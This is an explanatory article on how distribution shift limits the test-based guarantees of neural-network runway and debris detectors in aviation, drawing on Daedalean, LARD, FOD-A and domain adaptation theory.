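# Generalisation under distribution shift in safety-critical perception: runway and debris detection

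## What do runway and debris detectors do, and what is distribution shift?

A runway detector is a program that finds runways in images from a camera on an aircraft. A debris detector finds foreign object debris (FOD), such as bolts, tools, stones or strips of tyre. FOD is anything on a runway, taxiway or apron (the area where aircraft park) that does not belong there and could damage an aircraft. Most recent detectors of both kinds are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to example images instead of writing the rules by hand.

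The fitted function depends on its training examples. Engineers usually test it on images from the same source as the training images, so the score measures performance on that source. In operation, the images may come from another airport or camera, or show rain or an object that was absent from the training and test images. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training and test images and the process that produces images in operation.

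### Training and scoring a detector

Before training, a person, or software that knows the geometry of the scene, labels each image with the right answer, usually a rectangle (a "box") drawn tightly around the object. Engineers then split the labelled images into three sets. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the network's numbers repeatedly, reducing the average mismatch between the network's boxes and the labels. Engineers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose one. They keep the test set apart until the end, because developers consult the validation images so often that these may stop being an objective measure. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) gives this reason and describes a landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and then flew in front of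 staff from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A detector returns boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Whether a box counts as correct is usually decided by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Small objects are much harder to score well on, because an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU more. Suppose a bolt fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the right size but 4 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 60 pixels and the two boxes together cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43, which counts as a miss under the common requirement of at least 0.5. The same 4-pixel error on a runway 200 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.96.

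Now take a few test images that contain four bolts in total, and a detector that returns five boxes. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how far down the list of confidences one goes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
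| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) combines all these rows into one number. Each of the four bolts adds a quarter to the recall, so AP multiplies the precision at which the detector found each bolt by a quarter and adds the results: ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × 0, or about 0.69. The last term is zero because the detector never found the fourth bolt. With several classes of object, researchers average the APs and call the result mAP, which equals AP when there is only one class. An airport has to pick one threshold, and AP is the same whichever it picks. At 0.85 this detector finds two of the four bolts and raises no false alarms, while at 0.5 it finds three and raises one false alarm.

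### From an image to the aircraft's position

Airliners can already land themselves at airports with the right ground equipment, typically an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides the aircraft by radio. In *LARD*, a public dataset of runway images, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for wanting an alternative. The existing systems are expensive to install and maintain, they reduce the number of landings per hour, and a future airliner with only one pilot may need more help in the last minutes of a flight. Satellite navigation is another option, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that jamming and false signals can disable it. A camera doesn't need satellite signals or landing equipment on the ground.

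Daedalean's system works in three stages. In the first, a camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second, and a network draws a box around each runway in view. Conventional software links the boxes from one image to the next.

In the second stage, software enlarges the chosen box threefold, crops the image to it and scales the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. From this crop, a second network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline: the two coordinates of the point where its sides would meet in the distance, three angles, and a distance in pixels that locates the near end.

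The third stage needs no machine learning. The aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) also consists of six numbers, so a formula can convert one set into the other. The formula also needs the runway's true width, which the system looks up in a database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby. A filter then smooths the sequence of poses.

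Researchers disagree about what the second stage should look for. Ducoffe and colleagues label each runway by its four corners. Balduzzi and colleagues argue against relying on corners alone, because trees can hide them and because the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the runway's sides, so a small error in locating one corner causes a large error in height. Ducoffe and colleagues accept that this sensitivity remains a problem. They keep the corners because anyone can mark them on any image without information about the camera, including frames from landing videos on YouTube. This is a good reason to use corners in a public dataset, but a weaker reason to rely on them in an aircraft.

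*LARD 2.0*, the successor dataset (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), adopts the same three stages but tests only the first. An AP from such a benchmark measures how well the boxes fit, not how many metres off the final position is.

Several companies are working on this. Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. According to Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026), the aim is to provide an additional, independent source of position that could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment, but the work is still research and far from commercial certification. The application follows earlier projects, starting in 2018 with ATTOL, an attempt to taxi, take off and land by image recognition. A newer Airbus project, Optimate, also covers movement on the ground, and Euronews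 (2026) reports that Airbus is testing radar, laser scanners and cameras to spot obstacles. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, adds synthetic images to real ones to widen the range of conditions, for example for landing guidance at dusk and at night (Acubed, 2025). Daedalean had partnered with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne by 2021. LARD 2.0 comes from a group that includes Airbus, Thales and two French state bodies, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the defence procurement agency DGA.

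### Debris on the runway

The best-known debris accident is the loss of an Air France Concorde on 25 July 2000. The aircraft was taking off from Paris Charles de Gaulle when it ran over a metal strip that had fallen from a DC-10 five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, pieces of rubber hit the wing, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. The aircraft crashed onto a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. This account comes from *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (2022), the English translation of a report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, dated January 2002. The strip was 16 inches (about 40 centimetres) long, according to a BEA statement in The Independent's *Scrap of metal on runway 'caused Concorde crash'*.

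Airport staff had inspected the runway at about 4:30 that morning. They postponed the 15:00 inspection because of a fire brigade exercise and had still not done it when Concorde began its take-off at 16:42. An inspection at 15:00 would not have found the strip, because it was still attached to the DC-10. BEA concluded that at an airport this busy "only a permanent automatic detection system would ensure satisfactory surveillance".

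Cameras can look for debris from several places. Fixed cameras beside the runway cover the same pavement all day, but at long range and a shallow angle. A camera on an inspection vehicle passes much closer, but the vehicle has to occupy the runway. A drone can look straight down from a height the operator chooses, but it also needs a gap in the traffic. In all three cases, the debris is tiny in the image. If an image 4,000 pixels wide covers 20 metres of pavement, each pixel covers 5 millimetres and a 3-centimetre bolt is six pixels across.

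In *FOD-A*, Munyer, Huang and colleagues (2021) published a set of images for training detectors, with more than 30,000 labelled objects in 31 categories. They filmed the debris with handheld cameras and drones, and chose the categories from FAA documents, which list debris as varied as engine fasteners, luggage tags, chunks of asphalt and wildlife. In one year-long airport study that the FAA cites, metal made up over 60 percent of the debris found.

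Munyer and colleagues' first results also show why one has to check how a score was calculated. The YOLOv3 detector named the object correctly in only 12.42% of cases, yet its mean IoU was 47.58%. They averaged IoU only over the objects that the detector had named correctly, so the mean left out most of its mistakes.

### Some errors are much worse than others

AP gives equal weight to all errors of the same kind. Aviation engineers instead grade each failure by its consequences, from minor to major, hazardous or catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues graded the failures of their landing system in two uses, advising a pilot through a display and steering an aircraft that lands itself.

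| Failure | Advises a pilot | Lands the aircraft itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | minor | minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | minor | hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | minor | minor |
| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | major | catastrophic |

The network may make the same mistake in both columns. For the case with a pilot on board, Balduzzi and colleagues assume daylight and good visibility, so the crew sees from the window that the guidance is off and corrects the approach. Without a pilot, the aircraft may fly into the ground even though it has no mechanical fault. The "major" rating therefore depends on the pilot noticing in time, which is a fair assumption on a clear day but a weaker one at dusk. Balduzzi and colleagues include the second column only as an example, outside the scope of their project.

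A warning lowers the severity rating of wrong guidance to minor in every case. Total loss of the monitoring function is therefore rated as severely as unnoticed wrong guidance, which is major with a pilot and catastrophic without one.

A mild case of wrong guidance without a warning also occurred on a test flight in Florida in March 2021. A slightly wrong runway width in the database, rather than a fault in the networks, made the system underestimate the distance and the height. The monitoring that should have caught this did not exist yet.

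Errors in debris detection are also unequal, since a false alarm may close a runway for some minutes, while a missed strip of metal can destroy an aircraft.

### The conditions a detector is designed for

A detector's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which it is designed to work. In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues define an ODD that covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway's near end. The aircraft must stay within 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline, which allows about 314 metres of sideways deviation at 6,000 metres and about 15 metres at 280 metres. The runway must have the standard stripes at its start (the "piano"), and the weather must be ideal. LARD 2.0 also defines an Extended ODD for positions just outside these limits.

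Daedalean's ODD instead begins at 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres), requires visibility of more than 4 kilometres and the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, and excludes runways whose markings are covered by snow.

Debris datasets tend to be less explicit. Munyer and colleagues label pavement as dry or wet and leave out snow, reasoning that airports clear it promptly, but the FAA list they quote includes snow and ice as types of debris.

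An ODD lists the permitted conditions, while a distribution also specifies how often each kind of image occurs. A shift can therefore occur entirely inside the ODD. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their data had gaps for runways wider than 50 metres and for desert surroundings, both of which their ODD permits. An image of a wide desert runway at noon may thus be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning an input unlike those the training distribution produces, even though the system is supposed to handle it and may still do so correctly. Conversely, an aircraft slightly more than 2 nautical miles out is outside Daedalean's ODD, but the image hardly differs from the training images.

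### Four kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y the correct answer for it, such as the true boxes. The distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. It is the product of P(x), how often each image occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given image. A distribution shift is any change in P(x, y) between testing and operation, and its kind depends on whether P(x), P(y | x) or both change.

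In a covariate shift, the distribution of input images, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given image, P(y | x), stays the same. A runway seen at dusk or through a different lens is still a runway in the same place. A bolt on wet concrete is still a bolt, but wet conditions are less common in the FOD-A dataset, which has 26,647 labelled objects in dry conditions and 7,216 in wet ones.

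Semantic shift means the scene contains kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. For a runway detector, this could be a row of construction vehicles parked across the runway, if every training image showed an empty runway. For a debris detector, it could be a crashed hobby drone that fits none of the 31 categories. The network may miss the drone or label it as something else.

Sometimes distribution shift changes only how often familiar kinds of image appear. Bougacha and colleagues note that the first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Images with parallel runways therefore go from rare in the dataset to routine in use. For debris detectors, a change in frequency can sharply reduce precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A detector might raise an alarm on 95% of images with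 debris and on 1% of clean images. If half the test images contain debris, 99% of its alarms are correct. On a real runway, perhaps one image in 10,000 contains debris. The detector would then raise about one correct alarm and 100 false ones for every 10,000 images, so its precision would fall below 1% even though it treats each image as before.

Finally, the correct answer for the same image can change, which means that P(y | x) changes. An airport may close a runway for the night without putting anything on it that the camera can detect, so the image looks the same as it did the day before. Balduzzi and colleagues nevertheless require that their system never mistake a closed runway for an open one. An airport may also decide to count crumbs of rubber as debris when its staff used to label them as clean pavement. More images with the old labels would not help in either case.

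Real shifts usually combine several changes. A debris detector moved from Florida to an Alpine airport in winter has to handle different light, unfamiliar objects and a different frequency of debris, and possibly a different rule about what counts as debris. The cause cannot be identified from a fall in AP alone, and the remedies differ. A higher confidence threshold can recover some of the precision lost when debris is rarer, but a new rule about rubber crumbs requires new labels.

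## What does a good test score guarantee?

A test score supports a firm conclusion about new images if there is no distribution shift or, more precisely, if the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every image, in testing and in use, is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. The test images are then a random sample of the images the detector will process in operation, and the score has a margin of error, as an opinion poll does. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error measured on a dataset and the expected error on new inputs.

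### Hoeffding's bound

Take a detector that engineers have finished training. Count each test image as 1 if the detector misses the runway and as 0 if it finds it. The average over n images is the measured miss rate. The expected miss rate is the average over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe directly. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far apart the two can be: the probability that they differ by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

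gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound for test data this way. For 2,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 3.0 percentage points. A detector that missed the runway in 1% of those images therefore has an expected miss rate of at most about 4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 0.1 points takes 1.8 million. By contrast, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in 100 million multiplies the margin by only 2.3 for the same number of images.

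The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for ten adjustable numbers as for a billion. The bound requires that the detector was fixed before anyone looked at its test results. Suppose engineers test 20 finished detectors on the same 2,000 images and keep the best. Its score may be partly due to luck, so the margin has to hold for all 20. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the "union bound"), so the engineers use a δ of 0.05/20 for each detector, and the margin grows from 3.0 to 4.1 points. If they instead keep adjusting one detector after each test, this calculation fails because there is no fixed list of detectors to count.

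*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that careless testing of several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee. Daedalean marks some recordings as test data right after a flight and leaves them unlabelled until the final check. Cima and colleagues also stress that the guarantee must still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's own computer. Engineers often simplify a network to fit that hardware, which makes it a slightly different function from the one they tested.

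For debris, n can be much smaller than the test set. If only 60 of 10,000 images contain a bolt, only those 60 count towards the share of bolts missed, so the margin on that share is 18 points. Average precision needs a different calculation because it is not an average of per-image scores.

### A test without failures

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for a failure rate near one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. A test with no failures supports a much stronger conclusion. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln(0.05) is about −3. So after n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 2,000 images that is 0.15%, about a twentieth of Hoeffding's margin. A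 single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, state a general bound that adapts to the observed failure rate in this way. With no failures, it gives about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher because the bound also covers overestimates of the failure rate.

Showing that a detector fails on fewer than one image in a million would take about three million independent images without a failure, and the result would still be an average over the distribution. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a desert runway, and the detector fails on all of those images and only those. It would get through a test of 2,000 images without a failure about one time in seven, and the guarantee would be correct because its overall failure rate, 0.1%, is within the 0.15% limit.

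*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, contains a less extreme case. It examines a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and its angle to it, after touchdown. The network's mean squared error works out at about 6.4 over all 26,396 test images, but it is between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, and 15.7 at night. For a score between 0 and 1, that many independent images would give a margin of 0.8 percentage points. However, all the test images show one runway in a flight simulator, so the margin applies only to that simulated runway.

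The labels also limit the guarantee, because a bound on the error only bounds how much the network's output disagrees with them. If every labeller places the runway's near end slightly too far forward, a network that copies their mistake gets a perfect score.

### Bounds based on the network's complexity

Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish bounds based on evaluation data, like those above, from bounds based on the complexity of the network or its training. A complexity-based bound starts from the training error and usually needs no further images, which is useful when a trained person takes about 20 seconds to label each one. A test can show that a network generalises, but a complexity-based bound may also help to explain why.

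Hoeffding's bound does not apply to the training error directly, because the training algorithm chose the network for its success on those very images. The simplest repair, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, is to make the bound hold at once for every function that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are H such functions, the union bound adds ln(H) to the formula:

gap ≤ √( (ln(H) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

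The ln(H) term is enormous for a deep network. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln(H) is about 22 million. Daedalean had labelled just over 200,000 real images. Even if all of them went into training, the formula would put the gap at no more than 740 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take more than four billion images.

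Subtler measures of complexity, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, count how many ways the network could label a sample, but they have the same problem. A large network can memorise its training images and fail on everything else, and a bound that depends only on the type of network must hold for that outcome as well as for the good one that training usually finds. Other measures use the size of the trained weights, but Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, caution that some of these correlate negatively with generalisation. Choosing the network with the better value on one of those measures would tend to pick the worse detector.

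The most successful approach so far is PAC-Bayes. It applies to a randomised network, whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution around their trained values. The bound on its error grows with the distance between that distribution and a reference distribution, the "prior", chosen without the data used to compute the bound. A network that works well over a wide range of weights therefore gets a better guarantee than one that needs exact values. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. Results on harder problems were weak for some time. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a 2019 bound that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scored 65%.

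PAC-Bayes bounds have since become much tighter, but a test set still usually gives a tighter one. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares the two on 11 combinations of dataset and network, using PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior was fitted to part of the data, and finds the test-set bound tighter in ten. For one network that classifies small photographs, the measured error was 25.2%, the test-set bound 25.8% and the PAC-Bayes bound 29.0%. Foong (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, found that the sharpest test-set bounds also gave better guarantees on datasets of around 30 examples, even though PAC-Bayes doesn't require holding any data back from training.

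Work in 2026 has not changed this for runway images. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains non-vacuous bounds for standard deep networks by adding noise during training, which limits the influence of any single example, but it demonstrates them on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for the specific trained network instead of all networks of its type, which avoids the exponential growth with depth that made many earlier bounds vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a certifiable stand-in for the network, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the quality of the network's internal representation.

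It therefore still seems right to base the guarantee on evaluation data and use complexity measures to check for overfitting, as Balduzzi and colleagues recommended in 2021. A network overfits when it learns details peculiar to its training images. Standard bounds based on either evaluation data or complexity measures assume i.i.d. images, and allowing for a shift requires extra terms.

### Daedalean's guarantee

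Balduzzi and colleagues calculated an evaluation-based guarantee for the second network in their landing system. This network describes the runway's outline in six numbers and outputs a standard deviation for each as an estimate of its own uncertainty. Dividing the error in each number by its standard deviation gives a unitless normalised error, so a value of 2 means the error was twice the estimated uncertainty.

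For each of the six outputs, let μ be the expected normalised error and σ its standard deviation over all images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ − observed mean| ≤ √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n.

This is the ordinary margin of error for an average. The factor √2 × erf⁻¹(1 − δ), where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, is the number of standard deviations within which a normally distributed quantity stays with probability 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, it is 1.96. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted twelve statements (a mean and a standard deviation for each output) all to hold, with at most a one in ten million chance that any of them is wrong, which raises the factor to about 5.76. They assumed that σ is below 5 and n is one million, so the margin is 5 × 5.76 / 1,000, or about 0.029. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's sides would meet, the observed mean was 0.284, which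 puts the expected value between 0.255 and 0.313.

The error can be large even when the interval is narrow. Four of the six intervals exclude zero, so on these figures the network has a slight but consistent bias in four of its outputs. But the filter that later smooths the aircraft's pose assumes the errors average zero.

The calculation depends on four assumptions, some safer than others. The limit of 5 on σ looks cautious, since the observed standard deviations were between 0.51 and 0.73. Assuming that errors are normally distributed does little harm to the margin on the mean, because averages of many independent errors are close to normal. The assumption matters much more when engineers use the mean and standard deviation to predict how often very large errors will occur, and Balduzzi and colleagues' plots depart from the normal curve mostly at the extremes.

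The project never assembled a test set, so Balduzzi and colleagues took the means and standard deviations from validation images and assumed "optimistically" that a million test images would have given the same values. The six validation sets had about 2,000 images each. With all 12,000 images, the same formula gives a margin of 0.26, nine times as wide as with a million. Using validation images also breaks the rule that the detector must be fixed in advance.

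Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images at six frames per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professionals would then need about six weeks to label them. At 30 frames per second the flying would take nine hours, though they note that the images would be less diverse. The formula gives the same margin in both cases because it treats every frame as independent.

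### Why frames from one approach are not independent

Two frames taken a sixth of a second apart show the same runway in the same light from almost the same place, since an aircraft at 80 knots moves only about 7 metres in that time. If a shadow across the runway's near end causes the network to make an error in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

Elsewhere in their report, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how long one has to wait before a new error is effectively unrelated to the last. The average was 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, or 16 to 21 frames, depending on the output. It was 6 seconds for one of the angles in one approach to the Swiss airfield of Buochs. Dividing the number of frames by the wait in frames gives roughly the number of independent observations. A million frames are then worth about 47,000 to 61,000 independent observations, and the margin of 0.029 grows to between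 0.12 and 0.13. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete analysis should account for the correlation between errors, but their guarantee leaves it out.

The correction has a larger effect on the 3/n rule. At six frames per second, 2,000 frames last five and a half minutes, or fewer than four 90-second approaches. If 18 frames count as one observation, finding no failures in all 2,000 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2.7% instead of 0.15%.

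Even this is too generous, because the calculation first subtracts each approach's average error. An error that stays constant throughout an approach therefore adds nothing to the measured correlation, although it is the clearest case of frames failing together. If a feature of the runway causes the error, such as an unusual width or worn markings, thousands of frames amount to a single observation, which is a reason to count airports instead of images.

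### How a random split leaks images into the test set

Dependence between frames makes a test score less reliable when some of the related frames are in the training set. Suppose engineers pool the frames from all their flights and assign 85% of them to training at random. The chance that a test frame's two neighbours, the frames just before and just after it, are both missing from the training set is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. The other 98% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, so a network that has only memorised its training images can still score well. Researchers call this leakage. With debris, a random split of video frames puts the same bolt on the same patch of concrete into both sets, and the score then measures whether the detector recognises that bolt.

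Balduzzi and colleagues knew of the problem and built several validation sets to expose it. One consists of random frames from the flights used for training. Three contain whole approaches that they kept out of training, but to runways that appear in the training data. Another contains only runways absent from the training data. The table gives the errors for the runway's near end, partway through training.

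| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Errors within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from training flights | 1.6 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 28% |
| New runways | 17.3 | 27% |

At Buochs and in Florida, removing the near-copies hardly changed the median error. The median error on new runways was eleven times as large as on random frames. The random split thus seems to understate the error mostly because the same runways appear in both the training and test data, and keeping whole approaches together would not fix this. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it trained on.

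The last column also bears on the guarantee. If the network's uncertainty estimates were correct and its errors were normal, about 68% of the errors would fall within the reported standard deviation. On new runways, only 27% did. For normal errors centred on zero, that corresponds to a σ of about 2.9, whereas the guarantee's σ for this output is between 0.58 and 0.86. Later training may have narrowed the difference, but the limit of 5 looks less cautious for new runways.

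### The runway left out of the guarantee

Balduzzi and colleagues also removed one runway from the data before they calculated the guarantee, because the network's errors on it were clearly biased. They disclose this and suggest a lack of training data as the likely cause of the bias. They wanted to use the resulting error distribution to simulate the pose filter, and including this runway would have shifted the predicted glide path up or down.

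Leaving out the worst runway undermines the guarantee more than the missing million images do, since those could in principle be collected. A margin of error is valid only if nobody has selected the sample by its results. Without the worst runway, the interval describes runways on which the network turned out to work well, and a pilot approaching an unfamiliar airport cannot know whether its runway is one of them. The omitted error is also particularly dangerous because it points the same way in every frame. A filter can average out errors that vary from frame to frame, but a constant error passes through to the aircraft's estimated position.

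Suppose a test covers ten runways equally, and the mean normalised error is 2 on one of them and 0 on the others. The overall mean is 0.2 with the bad runway and 0 without it, and for a million frames the formula gives a margin of 0.029 in both cases. Neither mean describes a landing on the bad runway, where the error averages 2 throughout the descent. Another million frames from the same ten runways would narrow the margin but provide no information about an eleventh runway.

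## Why does the guarantee fail when the inputs change?

A detector's average error depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector. For example, suppose a hypothetical runway detector errs on 2% of day images and 60% of night images. If night images make up 2% of the test set, the test error is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 3%. For an airline that makes 40% of its approaches at night, the error is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 60%, or about 25%, even though the detector and the correct answer for each image are unchanged. The i.i.d. bounds still hold, but only for the error on the test set's mix of day and night images.

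### Reweighting the test images

If the test set contains some night images, and engineers know how often the aircraft will fly at night, they can correct the score by importance weighting. Each image gets a weight equal to its group's share in operation divided by its group's share in the test. Here a night image has a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and a day image 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. Suppose the test has 1,000 images, with 20 errors on the 980 day images and 12 errors on the 20 night images. The weighted error is (20 × 0.61 + 12 × 20) / 1,000, or about 25%, which is the correct error rate for operation.

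The same works for single images x, with the weight P_new(x) / P_old(x). The average weighted error over the old distribution is the sum, over all images, of

P_old(x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × error(x).

P_old(x) cancels, leaving the expected error under the new distribution. This holds only if the change is a pure covariate shift and every image that can occur in operation could also have occurred in the test.

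With only twenty night images, the estimate is noisy. Each error on a night image moves it by 2 percentage points. Another sample of twenty could easily contain 8 or 16 errors instead of 12, which would change the estimate to 17% or 33%. Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 12.4 points, compared with 4.3 points for 1,000 unweighted images, and is about what an unweighted test of 120 images would give. Even this margin assumes that the night images are independent, and consecutive frames from one approach are not.

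With no night images, the weight for night would be 0.40 divided by zero, which is undefined. The day images contribute 0.60 × 2% = 1.2% to the error in operation. The error at night could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total is between 1.2% and 41.2%, and no choice of weights can narrow this range.

Weighting by group also assumes that the night images in the test are typical of those in operation. If all twenty come from one brightly lit airport, a weight of 20 gives that airport more influence without making it typical. Finer groups help, but the test set soon has too few images to fill them. Two kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five kinds of surroundings make 40 groups, and few test sets will contain haze at night over snow. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, say that weighting needs very unrealistic sample sizes and that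 the same input will rarely appear in both the old and the new sample.

### A bound for the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require the two distributions to be equal. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a runway. A domain is a distribution of images together with the rule that gives the correct answers. For every network in a given set of possible networks,

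error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ.

The distance d depends only on the images. Any two networks from the set disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. In the day and night example, two networks that disagree on every night image but on no day images would disagree on 2% of the test images and 40% of the images in operation, so ½d is 38 percentage points.

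The joint error λ is the lowest sum of day and night errors that any single network can achieve. If some network errs on 2% of images in each, λ is at most 4 points. The bound on the error is then 3 + 38 + 4 = 45%. The true error is 25%, so the bound is correct but loose.

The proof compares the detector with that best network. On new images, the detector can be wrong only where the best network is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new images than on old ones. On old images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

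Engineers can estimate d without labels, because measuring how often two networks disagree doesn't require the correct answers. They train a classifier to tell which domain an image comes from, and the more accurate the classifier is, the larger the estimate of d. If every test image was taken by day and every image in operation is taken at night, the classifier can easily tell them apart, ½d reaches 100 percentage points, and the bound allows any error rate in operation.

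Measuring λ requires labels from the new domain, because λ includes the error rate there. Suppose two airports have the same pavement and the same objects on it, but only the second counts crumbs of rubber as debris. Crumbs are the only objects in 10% of the images from each airport. The unlabelled images do not differ, so d is zero. Yet any detector gives the wrong answer for the crumb images at one of the airports, so λ is at least 10 percentage points.

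### Unlabelled images cannot settle the answer

Domain adaptation builds a detector for a new domain using labelled images from an old domain and, typically, unlabelled images from the new one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without strong enough assumptions about how the domains are related.

To sketch the argument, suppose all the labelled images were taken by day, and the unlabelled night images show double rows of lights. Those rows could all be runways or all be roads. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same detector. Each answer the detector gives about a night image is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong on half of the night images or more. A pilot knows which case is real from experience that is not in the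 data.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds, and λ can be small in both, because each has some network that does well both by day and by night. But the algorithm has no way to identify that network.

Covariate shift and a small d are not enough either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show this with inputs placed at equal steps along a line. The odd-numbered points are the old domain, where the answer is always "no", and the even-numbered points are the new domain, where it is always "yes". The classifiers in this example can only cut the line in two, so they can barely distinguish the domains and d is close to zero. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the old points is wrong on almost every new one. Covariate shift holds only because no point occurs in both domains, so no point's answer can change. Photographs almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so the assumption rules out little for them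 too, unless one adds that similar images have similar answers.

A small d and a small λ are together sufficient, by the bound above. Reweighting the training images is not a substitute for these conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks with identical labelled and unlabelled data. Reweighting cuts the error in the new domain from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

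These are worst cases, and the same paper accepts that adaptation works in practice. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that unlabelled images from the new domain help in some settings, although the number of images needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that the situation can change drastically once some labels from the new domain are available.

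A popular training method (covered in a later section) makes the network's internal features look alike in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which the features match and the error in the old domain is small, but the network still fails in the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that matching the inputs cannot create labels where the old domain has no information. An engineer who relies on adaptation for night landings should therefore state what night and day images are supposed to have in common, and have someone label enough night images to check it.

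### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not everywhere the network will be used. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on these images may learn that any animal on grass is a cow.

Suppose a debris dataset shows every bolt in sunshine, with a hard shadow beside it. A detector that relies on the shadow will do well on the dataset's training and test images but miss bolts under an overcast sky.

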